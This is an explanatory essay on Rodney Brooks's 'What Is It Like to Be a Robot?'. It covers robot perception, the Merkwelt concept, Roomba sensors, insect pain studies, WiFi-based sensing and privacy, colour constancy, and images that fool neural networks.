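# Rodney Brooks's essay "What Is It Like to Be a Robot?"

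## What is Brooks asking, and why does he start from the senses?

*What Is It Like to Be a Robot?* is a long essay that the roboticist Rodney Brooks posted on his website in March 2017. Brooks spent much of his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he directed the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and he co-founded iRobot, which created the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He is now a professor emeritus and a co-founder of Robust AI, whose robots work alongside people in warehouses and factories, as Winn (2026) reported in *Helping robots fit into the human workplace*.

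Brooks meant the essay to open a series on what artificial intelligence could do at the time and might do soon, and he expected to disagree with much of the press coverage. In this first essay, he asks more narrowly what a robot can sense, how that differs from what people, dogs and octopuses sense, and what the difference will mean for anyone who shares a home with a robot.

The title comes from a 1974 paper by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, and Brooks was not the first to borrow it. Alexandra Horowitz's book on dogs, *Inside of a Dog* (2009), and Peter Godfrey-Smith's book on octopuses, *Other Minds* (2016), each have a section that echoes it, and both writers think there is something it is like to be the animal they write about. Brooks was fairly sure that the machines he was writing about had no experiences at all, so he had to change the question.

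### Nagel's bat

In the 1960s several philosophers proposed that mental states are physical states in the same sense that water is H2O or lightning is an electrical discharge. Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, objected that these comparisons leave out the one feature that makes the mind hard to explain. He defined a creature as conscious if and only if "there is something that it is like to be that ...". He was asking how it is for the bat to be a bat, not what being a bat resembles.

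Nagel brings up robots early in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" He points out that if someone explains the mind through functional states, which are defined by their role in producing behaviour, all of those states could also be ascribed to a robot that behaved like a person but experienced nothing. He adds in a footnote that such a robot might be impossible, since perhaps anything complex enough to behave like a person would have experiences, but that nobody could learn this just by analysing the concept of experience.

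Nagel chose bats because they are mammals, so hardly anyone doubts that they have experiences, yet most of them navigate by a sense that humans lack. People are less sure about wasps and flounders. A bat gives out rapid, high-frequency shrieks, and its brain correlates them with their echoes. This lets it discriminate the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of objects about as precisely as we can by sight.

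Nagel found that he couldn't get at a bat's experience by imagining it. He pictured himself with webbed arms and bad eyesight, catching insects in his mouth and spending his days hanging upside down in an attic, but this told him only what it would be like for him to behave like a bat. Adding to his own experience or subtracting from it didn't help either, because the materials still came from a human mind. He did think we could form a rough, schematic idea of the bat's experience. We can suppose that bats feel some version of pain, hunger and fear, and that sonar is a kind of three-dimensional forward perception, but we can't grasp the specific character of these states.

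Nagel's main argument was that science, though it looks like the better route, leads away from experience. Facts about experience embody a point of view, and objective description works by dropping points of view. This does no harm when the subject is lightning. A Martian scientist with no sense of sight could find out what lightning is, though never how a flash looks to us. The look of the flash is only our way of encountering lightning, and physics gets closer to what lightning is by leaving the look out. But when the subject is how an echo is for a bat, an account in terms of pulses and nerve cells, which any species could follow, leaves out the experience we wanted to understand.

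Nagel used "point of view" to mean a type that similar creatures share. He thought people can take up one another's point of view fairly well, but less well the more another creature differs from them. In a footnote, he mentions blind people who detect nearby objects with vocal clicks or taps of a cane. He suggests that someone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine very roughly what a bat's sonar is like. Brooks uses nearly the same case. He writes that a sighted person knows what it feels like for another sighted person to cross a room full of furniture, but has a much harder time imagining what it is like for a blind person who crosses it by clicking their tongue.

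Nagel did not conclude that physicalism, the view that mental states are physical, is false. He thought we might have evidence for it without understanding how it could be true. He compared us to a person who knows nothing of metamorphosis, locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later.

Nagel's paper closes with an often forgotten proposal for an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experience that would not depend on empathy or imagination and would convey at least part of what an experience is like to beings who could never have it. One might try, for example, to develop concepts for explaining sight to a person blind from birth. Nagel thought loose analogies, such as red being like the sound of a trumpet, are useless for this, as anyone who has seen red and heard a trumpet will know. He thought the structure of perception was a better prospect,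 though he expected the method to reach a limit eventually.

This part of Nagel's paper comes closest to what Brooks attempts, since Brooks also wants to describe an alien way of perceiving from the outside, by its structure. But Brooks says he is "taking Nagel's advice" when he largely removes consciousness from the discussion, which is an odd reading of Nagel, who proposed to leave out the brain for a while and keep the experience.

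### Uexküll's tick

Brooks took his vocabulary from Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944), a Baltic German biologist whose ideas Horowitz also uses. In *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, von Uexküll (1934) asks the reader to picture a summer meadow with a soap bubble around every creature. Each bubble contains only what that creature perceives. Inside one, many of the meadow's colours disappear and other features are rearranged.

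His best-known example is the tick. After mating, the female climbs to the tip of a twig. She has no eyes, but her skin is sensitive to light, which guides her up. She waits there until she detects butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, and then she lets go. If she lands on something warm, she has reached her prey, and she looks for a hairless spot, burrows in and drinks. If she lands on something cold, she has missed and has to climb again. When experimenters offered ticks fluids other than blood behind artificial membranes, the ticks drank anything of the right temperature, so taste plays no part.

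Three German terms describe this, and the newer translation of the same book, *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, prints two of them beside the English. The *Merkwelt*, or perception world, is what the animal can sense. The tick can sense butyric acid, warmth, the feel of bare skin, and light falling on its own skin. The *Wirkwelt*, or effect world, is what the animal can act on. For the tick, this is the twig it climbs, the skin it pierces and the blood it draws. Together they make up the *Umwelt*, the world as it exists for that animal. The tick is blind and deaf, so its *Umwelt* doesn't include the look of an approaching deer or the sound of its hooves.

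Horowitz works with the Umwelt, but Brooks has "always preferred" the Merkwelt, for a practical reason. The Umwelt includes the creature itself, which raises the question of what the creature feels. The Merkwelt can be treated separately as a capability, defined by what the creature can and cannot detect. This lets Brooks discuss it "without getting (too) tied up with consciousness", though he does go on to spend several pages on consciousness.

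Von Uexküll gives Brooks some support for the idea that one can compile a Merkwelt without answering Nagel's question. He wrote that we do not ask how butyric acid smells to the tick and only register that it serves as a signal for the animal. But von Uexküll would have refused to apply the word "Merkwelt" to a robot. He imagines an argument between a physiologist, who finds sense organs, muscles and connecting nerves in the tick but no trace of anybody operating them, and a biologist, who replies that a stimulus requires a subject to perceive it. Von Uexküll sided with the biologist and thought that an animal resembles the engineer, never the machine. Brooks describes a robot as the physiologist describes the tick, in terms of sensors, motors and the wiring between them, and does not address the disagreement.

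Brooks points out that a robot's Merkwelt is far easier to establish than an animal's. For an animal, a biologist has to guess from its anatomy what the sense organs pick up and then test the limits in a laboratory. Even then, an animal that ignores a stimulus may have sensed it and not cared, and a signal may reach some parts of the brain and miss others. A robot's builders chose its sensors, and they can measure exactly what makes a bit flip in a sensor's output and follow the value through the wiring and the code. In theory, Brooks writes, this gives complete access to a robot's Merkwelt, which we hardly have for animals or even for ourselves. He warns, however, that some newer AI techniques make a robot's Merkwelt less transparent.

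### The Merkwelt in Brooks's robots

Brooks had been using the word for thirty years by then. In a note to the essay he dates his first use to an MIT laboratory memo of 1986. It turned up again in *Intelligence without Representation*, a paper that he wrote in 1987 and that finally appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1991. (He was surprised to learn from Wikipedia that he was partly responsible for the word's existence in English.)

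The paper attacked the dominant approach to AI, in which programmers described a piece of the world in symbols and a central process reasoned over the description. In Brooks's example, a program might store the facts that a person can sit on a chair and can stand on one. Before those facts are in the machine, a human has already done the difficult work of picking chairs out of a cluttered room and deciding which of their properties matter.

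Brooks put his objection in von Uexküll's terms. Every animal species has its own Merkwelt, or perceptual world, and so must every species of robot, because its sensors are nothing like ours. A description that suits people may therefore be useless to a robot. The Merkwelt that programmers supply also comes from introspection, which may be a poor guide even to human perception. Brooks remarked that most people never notice the large blind spot in their field of view.

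Brooks had worked in the symbolic tradition himself. *Intelligence without Representation* (Jordanous, 2020), a history of Brooks's paper of the same name, quotes a 1997 interview in which he recalled the mathematics he had once used to move robot limbs. He said that an insect can fly and navigate with about a hundred thousand neurons, so it cannot be doing calculations like that. He also estimated that the basics of moving and reacting took some 3.5 billion years to evolve, while writing took about 5,000, so he thought researchers were putting far too much effort into language and logic.

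His alternative was layered control, also known as subsumption architecture. The paper explains it with a mobile robot that at first only avoids hitting objects. The robot moves away when its sensors register something close by, and halts if something blocks its path. Each movement changes the next sensor reading, which sets the next movement. This control loop needs no map and no notion of what the obstacle is.

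Once the avoidance layer works in a real room, the builders add a layer that makes the robot head for distant places it can detect. The new layer runs in parallel with the old one. It sends motor commands through the avoidance layer, checks how far the robot has got and sends corrections. If a box is in the way, the avoidance layer steers around it as before. The upper layer has no information about boxes, so it detects only that the heading is off and corrects it. The robot reaches the far side of the room by what looks like a planned detour, but no part of it planned one.

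Jordanous describes a more ambitious descendant, Herbert, which collected drink cans around the MIT laboratories. Visitors kept coming to watch, so the rooms kept changing. Herbert used infrared and laser sensors to follow walls and avoid people, and it grasped cans as it came across them. A conventional robot would have needed an internal model of the laboratory, and would have had to do more computing whenever a visitor stood where the model showed empty floor. Jordanous acknowledges that this comparison is hypothetical, but the conventional robots of the day did move very little for the time they spent processing. Brooks's advice was to "use the world as its own model", meaning that a robot should look again instead of consulting a stored description.

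Critics took the paper's title to mean that a robot should have no internal representations. Brooks later called that a misreading. He had rejected explicit goals and complete, central descriptions of the world, but he allowed that a robot could hold partial models.

A robot of this kind has little to act on besides its current sensor readings. To explain why it turned left, one has to ask what it could detect at that moment, not what a person would have noticed in its place. Brooks had built his career on asking what a robot can detect, which largely explains why he started there when he took up Nagel's question.

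### The changed question

Brooks accepts Nagel's point about imagination and extends it to machines. If robots ever have mental states and know it, he thinks we probably won't be able to imagine being one. He believes we can imagine "some lesser aspects of being a robot, purely objectively", and he says this will be the essay's main point. An engineer can check these aspects: which signals the robot receives, which differences between them it detects, and where in the machine they have any effect.

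The essay adapts Nagel's title but answers a question about information. That question is easier to answer, because a robot's sensors have specifications and an experience does not. But it leaves out the subjective experience Nagel asked about, since a blind Martian could understand the specifications as well as anyone. Brooks admits that consciousness "keeps slipping its way in" because it is the only way we have of thinking about thinking. He first tries the method on the Roomba.

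## Does a Roomba have a point of view?

Before discussing the Roomba, Brooks has to decide what would count as evidence that a creature has experiences if it can't describe them. He takes his signs of experience from animals, mostly from Godfrey-Smith's work on octopuses and Horowitz's on dogs.

### Signs of experience

In 1956 experimenters trained octopuses to respond differently to a large square and a small one, to earn a reward or avoid a shock. A small square close up can fill as much of the visual field as a large one farther away, but the octopuses chose correctly at any distance. Brooks takes this ability, called perceptual constancy, to suggest that the octopus treats the square as an object that stays the same wherever the octopus sees it from. He writes that this "feels like the square is a subjective experience to the octopus", and that insects lack this ability.

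This is a weak sign on its own. A robot with a camera and a rangefinder could pass the test by multiplying the square's apparent width by its distance, and hardly anyone would think that doing the multiplication felt like anything to the robot.

Brooks also looks at how animals respond to injury. An octopus jumps and flails when a fish bites it, and it protects a serious wound. Zebrafish injected with a chemical that probably causes pain will leave their favourite surroundings for water containing a painkiller. Insects, on Godfrey-Smith's account, keep using whatever body parts still work and don't appear to notice the damage. Godfrey-Smith treats this difference as a threshold for awareness of pain.

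Two more signs are memory for past episodes and a sense of self. A dog that sees its owner packing a bag may become unhappy before anyone has left. Although dogs don't recognise themselves in mirrors, Brooks thinks they have some idea of how to behave in company. His dog never climbed on a table in front of the family, but the gardener said that when they were out, she stood on the kitchen table and barked at him while he mowed. Brooks doesn't decide which of these signs matters most, and he wonders whether experience is a collection of many small abilities.

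He then describes a patient whose case makes the signs harder to interpret. In 1988, carbon monoxide poisoning damaged the brain of a woman known as DF. She felt almost blind and saw only vague patches of colour. She could still walk around obstacles and reliably post a letter through a slot that researchers set at various angles, but she couldn't describe the slot's angle or indicate it by pointing. The human brain seems to process vision in two streams, one for guiding movement and one for recognising and describing objects. DF had lost the second stream and, with it, the experience of seeing.

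Brooks sees something similar in octopuses. Their eyes appear to be colour-blind, but their skin seems to be sensitive to colour and adjusts their camouflage without the animal deciding to do so.

If DF can steer around a chair without seeing it, then a robot's ability to do the same is not evidence of experience. The octopus's performance with the squares is slightly better evidence, because telling kinds of object apart is closer to what DF lost.

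### What a Roomba senses

The early Roombas had a few sensors, and each fed one or two behaviours. The dirt sensor was added a little later.

| Sensor | What it registers | What the robot does | What the signal has no link to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump | Contact with an obstacle | Turns away | Any record of where the obstacle was |
| Cliff (infrared, facing down) | A drop in the floor | Backs away from the edge | Any record of where the stairs are |
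| Wheel drop | A wheel hanging lower than normal | Stops driving forward | Whether the wheel still works |
| Infrared beam | A "virtual wall" set up by the owner, or the charging station's beacon | Turns back at the wall, or lines up on the beacon and parks | The layout of the home |
| Battery voltage | Remaining charge | Stops cleaning and wanders until it detects the beacon | How dirty the floor still is |
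| Full bin | No room for more dirt | Goes to the charging station; the first version stopped, played a tune and shut down | How much dirt the robot has just collected |
| Dirt | The amount of dirt coming in | Circles over the same small area | Every other behaviour |

Most of Brooks's argument is in the last column. A Roomba could "feed" heavily and then register that it was "satiated", but nothing in its hardware or software connected the two events. If a drive wheel failed, the robot kept going in a circle. If its brushes caught a tassel or a power cord, it strained on the spot until the motors cut out. Later models detected the extra load and reversed the brushes, but they did not record where the tassel was, so they could catch on it again. Brooks points out that even a flatworm with 2,000 neurons changes its behaviour with experience.

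The robot's random wandering also had a physical reason. An ordinary vacuum cleaner needs about 300 watts to pull dirt out of a carpet, which would drain a small battery within minutes. The Roomba instead loosened dirt with brushes and sucked up fine dust through a narrow slit, using only 30 watts. Larger particles stayed on top of the carpet until the brushes caught them on a later pass. Because the robot crossed the same patch many times by chance, it didn't need to remember where it had been.

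In a footnote, Brooks describes a problem with the bin sensor that the designers did not foresee. iRobot had built a model two-level apartment, where engineers spread dirt on the floors and tested prototypes. The small bin never came close to filling up in one cleaning there, so they had the robot stop if the bin became full. In customers' homes, Roombas began stopping under beds, where most people had never cleaned and hairballs filled the bin. Owners had to crawl under the beds to retrieve their robots, but the problem ended after a few cleanings had removed the dirt.

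Nothing in a Roomba distinguished the floor under a bed from any other floor, so the engineers knew that it didn't like being there, though someone who found it there every day might have thought it did. But the engineers hadn't been able to predict this behaviour from what they knew about its sensors, because it also depended on the state of other people's bedrooms.

Newer Roombas have an upward-facing camera and use a visual form of SLAM, building a map while working out their position in it. The robot uses its wheel rotations to estimate how far it has travelled, but the direction of a carpet's pile alone can throw the estimate off by 10 percent, and estimates of turns are much less accurate. So the robot also stores visual features of the room and corrects its position when it detects one again. It uses the map to keep track of the areas it has covered and to spread its limited cleaning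 time over the rest.

Brooks calls the map "as close as a Roomba gets to episodic memory". It records places but not events, so a Roomba can store that it has covered the floor beside the sofa, but not that it got tangled up there on Tuesday.

Brooks concludes that Roombas are insect-like and have no subjective experience. He thinks it plausible that someone could program a sense of self into a Roomba with a camera, and perhaps even install a "very tenuous subjective experience", but he doesn't explain what they would install. He seems to have in mind some wider sharing of signals, because he writes that in future robots, whether a signal counts as an experience will depend partly on how the robot passes it on to its other processing. The early Roomba does badly by that standard, but the standard is an assumption about experience that inspecting a Roomba couldn't confirm.

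### Does a machine have a Merkwelt?

Von Uexküll thought that a stimulus needs a subject to perceive it, which would rule out a Merkwelt for a Roomba. In *Does a robot have an Umwelt?* (2001), the Danish philosopher of biology Claus Emmeche examined whether von Uexküll was right, with Brooks's earlier robots among his examples. Emmeche defines an Umwelt as the world that an animal experiences, so by his definition a robot with an Umwelt would have experiences.

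Emmeche first lays out the case for the robot. On this view, an Umwelt requires only a control loop, and simple robots have one, so they have an Umwelt. Opponents reply that the loop supports an Umwelt only if it belongs to a living subject. Emmeche admits that this reply can look like an intuition presented as an argument, since it assumes that animals have some hidden ingredient that machines lack.

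But he thinks the case for the robot proves too much. The governor on a steam engine also has a loop. When the flywheel speeds up, the governor reduces the fuel supply and the wheel slows down. If a loop were enough for an experienced world, the governor would have one too.

Emmeche's stronger argument is about evidence. We each know we have experiences, and we infer that other people have them because they are like us. We extend this inference to dogs and, with less confidence, to snakes. Biology supports the inference because their brains and ours descend from the same ancestral organ. A robot has no such ancestry, so even behaviour exactly like an animal's wouldn't justify the inference. Emmeche doesn't rule out an Umwelt in some future machine, but he thinks it would depend on the machine's materials as well as its organisation.

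Emmeche would also reject the way Brooks separates the Merkwelt from the creature. He thinks the signals that make up an animal's Merkwelt have a felt quality, which a list of sensor readings leaves out.

*Turning Away from an Anthropocentric View on Robotics* (Soma and Herstad, 2018) applies von Uexküll's terms to a robotic lawnmower whose owners call it Roberto. The mower detects a boundary wire around the lawn, a guide wire to its charging station, collisions, being lifted, its battery level and the time. It detects chairs, trees and people only by hitting them, so they are all the same thing to it, a "crash-object". Between collisions its world is empty. The guide wire is always there, but it is part of the robot's world only on trips to and from the charging station.

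In late summer, apples fall on the lawn. They don't set off the crash sensor, so Roberto drives over them until its knives jam and it switches off. It also gets stuck on a small hill when the grass is wet. Von Uexküll held that every animal fits its world completely, and that a tick's few signals make its behaviour reliable. Soma and Herstad conclude that Roberto doesn't fit its garden in this way. Evolution shaped the tick's senses together with its way of life, but people built Roberto to serve their own needs, and they have to free it when it gets stuck.

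The two authors state that robots are not subjects and that they use words such as "perceive" only as metaphors. Used this way, the vocabulary is useful because it directs attention to what a chair or an apple is for the machine, and it explains why Roberto jams and why Roombas stopped under beds. But it describes much less than von Uexküll had in mind, and Brooks's readers could easily miss the difference because he uses the same word for the octopus and the vacuum cleaner.

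### Would a wiring diagram answer Nagel?

In Brooks's view, a Roomba's builders have, in theory, complete access to its Merkwelt, or perceptual world. Even if iRobot gave everyone that access, we couldn't tell from a wiring diagram whether the robot has experiences. If it has none, Nagel's question of what it is like to be a Roomba doesn't arise, and the diagram leaves nothing out.

Scientists can trace both of DF's visual streams, but they learned which one goes with the experience of seeing because she could tell them that she saw no slot. A machine's wiring diagram includes no such report. A report from the machine would not settle the matter either, since its builders could have programmed it to give one.

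The roboticist Alan Winfield had long assumed that if a robot ever had experiences, its designers could not know what they were like. In Robohub's *The feeling of what it is like to be a robot* (2014), he wondered whether a person might get close to knowing by operating a robot remotely. The operator would wear a headset that moved the robot's camera whenever she turned her head, and gloves that controlled the robot and let her feel what it touched.

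Winfield thought she might even come to feel that the robot's body was her own. In the rubber hand illusion, a researcher hides a person's hand, puts a rubber one in view and strokes both with a brush. Within a minute or two the person feels that the rubber hand is hers, and she flinches when the researcher attacks it with a hammer. Another team had produced the same effect for a whole body, using a mannequin with a camera on its head.

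Winfield claimed only that the operator could learn what it is like to sense and act as a robot does. She could not learn what it is like to think like one, and the robot has no experience for her to share. His proposal is a better-equipped version of Nagel's attempt to imagine hanging upside down in an attic, and it has the same limit. The operator would learn only what it is like for a person to be in the robot's place.

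The setup also creates a problem for any account of experience based on sensors alone. The robot's camera and microphones, and its Merkwelt as Brooks defines it, could be the same whether a person or a program is in control. A person controlling the robot certainly experiences the room, though the experience is hers and not the robot's. On Winfield's view, there is no experience when a program is in control.

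### Are insects like Roombas?

Brooks calls early Roombas insect-like partly because he thinks insects have no subjective experience either. He had some grounds for this view when he wrote. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees*, published a month after his essay, noted that there were still no reports of bees grooming an injured body part for a prolonged period. But hardly anyone had measured how bees groom their injuries.

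The evidence has changed since. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, let bumblebees choose between feeders marked with different colours. Two of the feeders always held a 40 percent sugar solution, and the researchers heated these to 55 °C in the second half of the test. When the cool feeders also held 40 percent sugar, the share of visits to the hot ones fell from 50 to 30 percent. The weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more the bees put up with the heat. The bees used learned colour cues to choose a feeder before tasting anything, so the trade-off took place in the brain and was not a simple reflex.

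Two years later, Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024), in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, tested the old claim that insects ignore their injuries. They touched one of each bee's antennae with a probe at 65 °C. Over the next two minutes, the bees groomed that antenna for 6.7 seconds on average and the other for 0.8 seconds. Bees touched with an unheated probe showed no clear difference. The effect was brief, and over the full 25 minutes of observation the heated probe led to no more grooming than the unheated one.

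Bergstrøm (2026) reported in *Da forskerne svei følehornet til sirisser* that crickets with a singed antenna also reacted as if they were in pain. The effects of an injury can last for days in ants. In *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026) removed or burned the end of one leg. Four days later, ants with an amputation began to speed up on a warming plate at 36 °C, while uninjured ants did so at 38 °C. Burned ants reacted earlier than uninjured ants by one measure and later by another. Shortly after the injury, 43 percent of the burned ants limped, though a limp may only show that a leg no longer works.

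None of this proves that insects feel pain. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, review a wide range of evidence, including bees that roll balls for no reward and bees that skip difficult tasks. They also describe flying bumblebees that inspect a gap from several angles and judge its width against their own bodies, which is hard to reconcile with Brooks's remark that insects lack perceptual constancy. But they caution that animals that can't escape repeated shocks often stop trying, which looks like despair, and that researchers have produced the same behaviour in headless cockroaches.

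In the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, issued in April 2024, a group of scientists and philosophers said there is "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in many invertebrates, including insects. The first signatories included Godfrey-Smith, whose account of injured insects Brooks had relied on (Quanta Magazine, *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare*, 2024). The philosopher Kristin Andrews, one of the organisers, calls this a "fairly conservative position" on her page about the declaration. A critic writing in The Transmitter called it a "broad overstatement" that could harm research. The bee evidence also comes largely from one research group, Lars Chittka's in London, and Chittka signed the declaration. Still, Brooks's assumption that insects experience nothing is no longer safe.

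If insects have experiences, calling a robot insect-like no longer implies that it has none. That doesn't make the Roomba a better candidate for experience, because the same experiments show how little it resembles a bee. A bee weighs heat against sugar using a colour it has learned, whereas an early Roomba with a low battery stopped cleaning however much dirt it was picking up.

A programmer could fix that in a few lines of code by letting the robot run its battery lower on dirty floors. The Roomba would then make a trade-off much like the bee's, but few people would think it felt anything. Chittka and colleagues expect sceptics to use this kind of example against the bees. They reply that creatures that merely pretend to pass tests for consciousness would be too wasteful to evolve, and that engineers and evolution arrive at similar behaviour by entirely different routes. This reply defends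 the case for bee consciousness, but it also means that Brooks can't interpret the signs he collected from octopuses and dogs in the same way when an engineer has built them into a robot.

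## What changes when a robot senses more and learns to see?

Everything an early Roomba could sense fit in a short table. Brooks expected later home robots to sense far more, because phones had made the parts cheap. In 2017 Samsung and Qualcomm were selling circuit boards with most of a phone's electronics for about $100. The boards had eight processors, circuits for two high-definition cameras, chips for finding faces and processing speech, and WiFi and Bluetooth radios. Adding GPS, motion sensors and a cellular radio would bring the total to perhaps $200. Brooks wrote that anyone thinking of building a home robot in the next five years "would be crazy not to" use these parts.

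If Brooks was right, home robots would use the same sensors as phones, because phone buyers had already paid for their development. Those sensors were not chosen for housework, and several would give robots senses that humans lack.

### The senses of a phone

Brooks writes that a robot with such a board could "smell" every WiFi and Bluetooth device in the house. A printer stays in one place, so it can serve as a landmark. A watch or fitness tracker moves around with its owner, so the robot could recognise someone coming up behind it without turning a camera. But it would be recognising only the watch, so it would mistake anyone who borrowed the watch for the owner.

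An infrared camera could detect the heat left on a chair where someone sat, and perhaps a trail showing which way they walked. Dogs get this kind of information about the past by smell. A robot might also work out whether a wall is concrete or wood, or whether a truck is passing outside, by comparing the arrival times of several radio signals.

Brooks thinks robots might also use other devices in the house. Terms of service that nobody reads could give a robot's maker access to the microphones in smart speakers, the cameras in smoke detectors, and records of what the owner has just bought. He worries about privacy, and compares such a robot to an extremely controlling parent of teenagers.

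Brooks also worries that robots will have trouble understanding human limits. A person notices that it is dark outside, but a robot could work this out from the date and time. If the robot navigates by infrared, it can move easily through an unlit hallway, and its sensors would not indicate that a person might trip over a bucket there. Brooks suggests giving robots a model of what people can sense. He adds that robots that depend on satellites and networks would stop working in a war or similar disaster, just when people needed them most.

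### Sensing people by radio

Brooks's most surprising example came from Dina Katabi's group at MIT, which detected people's breathing, heart rate and even emotions from reflected radio waves. *Emotion Recognition using Wireless Signals* (Zhao, Adib and Katabi, 2016) describes a device that sends out a weak signal and measures the phase of the reflection, which is the point the wave has reached in its cycle. The phase equals 2πd/λ, where d is the distance the wave travelled and λ is its wavelength. The wavelength was about five centimetres, so movements of a millimetre or less changed the phase measurably.

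Breathing moves the chest much further than a heartbeat does, which hides the heartbeat in the signal. But breathing is slow and steady, while a heartbeat is abrupt, so the researchers looked at acceleration instead of distance. They didn't know what shape a heartbeat would have in the signal, so their program started with a blank template and divided the signal into stretches of a plausible length for a heartbeat. It averaged these to get a better template, used that to divide the signal again, and repeated this until the result stopped changing much. It measured the length of each beat with an average error of 3.2 milliseconds.

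To test emotion recognition, the researchers asked twelve people to bring on joy, pleasure, sadness or anger by recalling memories or using music and pictures. The system identified the emotion 87 percent of the time when the researchers had trained it on the same person, and 72 percent of the time when one version had to work for everyone. Guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. The participants sat alone, and half of them had acting experience, so recognizing emotions in a busy kitchen would be much harder. The radio detected heartbeats, and the researchers needed the participants' reports of what they had felt to match those heartbeats to emotions.

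Brooks writes that the group used ordinary WiFi signals, but this experiment needed a purpose-built radio that swept a range of frequencies. Ordinary WiFi hardware can now do some of the same things. UC Santa Cruz's *WiFi signals can measure heart rate* (2025) describes Pulse-Fi, a system that measures heart rate with WiFi chips costing $5 to $10. After five seconds it was accurate to about half a beat per minute, and it worked up to three metres away. Kocheta, Bhatia and Obraczka (2025) tested it on their own recordings and on a separate set from 118 people.

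WiFi can also identify people who carry no device. Modern routers aim their signals at phones and laptops using reports that each device regularly sends back about how the signal reached it. These reports are unencrypted, so anyone in range can record them. Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025), in *BFId*, recorded 197 people walking through a room and trained a neural network on the data. The network identified them from the reports with 99.5 percent accuracy, and it still worked reliably when they wore a backpack or carried a crate.

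The method has limits that matter in a home. The researchers tested it only on people in the training data, so they couldn't tell how it would handle a stranger. When they trained the network on reports from one device and tested it on those from a device elsewhere, accuracy usually fell below 5 percent. This matters for a robot that drives around, because its viewpoint would change all the time.

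Companies have begun to sell simpler versions. IEEE, the engineering body behind the WiFi standards, published a standard for WiFi sensing in September 2025. Ropitault, Blandino and colleagues, in *IEEE 802.11bf*, mention detecting whether anyone is present as one use. Todt and colleagues had criticised the plans for the standard because they included no privacy protections. Stan (2026), in *Comcast turns millions of routers into motion detectors*, reported that the American internet provider Comcast began offering motion detection on tens of millions of home routers in August 2026. Customers have to switch the feature on, and Comcast says it doesn't identify anyone. But Schneier (2026), in *Wireless Routers as Motion Detectors*, quotes terms that let the company disclose the data in law enforcement investigations "without further notice".

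Robot vacuums have gained sensors too. Campbell (2026) reported in *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* that the Romo 2 range has mopping arms that use lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Brooks didn't include lidar in his list of phone parts, though he expected builders to add some sensors that phones lacked.

Recent developments support Brooks's worry about privacy. Godwin (2026), in *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of*, warned owners about how much these machines record and share. DJI added a mode that lets the Romo 2 work offline, according to Wilmot (2026), in *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums*. With some robots, a stranger may be watching directly. An operator in a virtual-reality headset controls 1X's home robot NEO, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним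 неловким нюансом* (2026).

### Red strawberries without red pixels

Adding sensors to a robot doesn't determine how it will interpret their readings. Brooks first shows this with human vision, using a picture of strawberries by the Japanese psychologist Akiyoshi Kitaoka. The strawberries look red, but the picture contains almost no red. A screen mixes each pixel from red, green and blue, each on a scale from 0 to 255. Brooks checked all 734,449 pixels and found only 122 in which red was the largest value, never by more than 6. One of those pixels, with values of 192, 186 and 186, looks grey on its own.

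People see red in the picture because of colour constancy, the tendency to see an object as the same colour under different lighting. Suppose a strawberry reflects 80 percent of red light and 20 percent of green and blue. Under cyan light with 60 units of red and 240 each of green and blue, it reflects 48 units of each colour, so the light reaching the eye from it is grey. A white plate beside it reflects 60, 240 and 240 units, which is cyan. Dividing the strawberry's values by the plate's gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, which is red. The visual system does something similar when it discounts the cyan cast over the whole picture, as The Philadelphia Inquirer explained.

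Brooks attributes the effect partly to our experience of seeing strawberries under all sorts of lighting. Knowing the fruit may help a little, but the effect doesn't depend on it. In *No Red Strawberries*, Bach replaced the strawberries with plain ovals of similar colours, and the ovals still looked reddish. In *Color constancy demonstrations with strawberry images*, Kitaoka (2017) made strawberries that appear blue or cyan, although their pixels are neither colour.

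The correction may not require much intelligence either. Shapiro and Kitaoka (2018) studied a similar picture of a tomato and found that a simple filter could recover the red by removing gradual changes across the image, such as an even cyan cast, and keeping the local differences. A programmer could give a robot the same filter. Without some such correction, a robot sent to fetch the red fruit could find no red in the picture, even with a good camera.

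### Images bred to fool a network

Brooks expected robots to interpret what they sense with deep learning, in which a network of many layers learns from examples. As evidence that such networks see differently from people, he cites *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). The researchers used AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 classes. They evolved images that AlexNet labelled with high confidence, although people could not recognise the object in them.

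Each image came from a small set of linked equations that took a pixel's position, x and y, and gave its colour. For example, a bell curve applied to x makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and a sine wave applied to y makes bands that repeat down the image. The program kept the highest-scoring image for every class. It picked one of these at random, made random changes to its equations and ran the new image through AlexNet. If the new image scored higher than the saved image for any class, it replaced that image. Brooks describes pairs of equations "mating" and passing on parts to their children, but Nguyen and colleagues describe random mutation.

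After 5,000 generations, the median confidence across all classes was 88 percent. The figure of about 99 percent in Brooks's essay is an average for images that the researchers chose to show their variety. They also tried mutating individual pixels, which produced images that look like television static. The median confidence for these was only 22 percent after 20,000 generations, but in 45 classes AlexNet still labelled static as a particular object with at least 99 percent confidence.

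Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures, and many of the images do contain some feature of their class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". The network had learned p(y|X), the probability of a label y given an image X, but had no estimate of p(X), how likely such an image is to occur. It also had to divide its confidence among the 1,000 classes, with no option for "none of these". Red stitching was enough to separate baseballs from the other 999 classes, so the image didn't need to show a ball.

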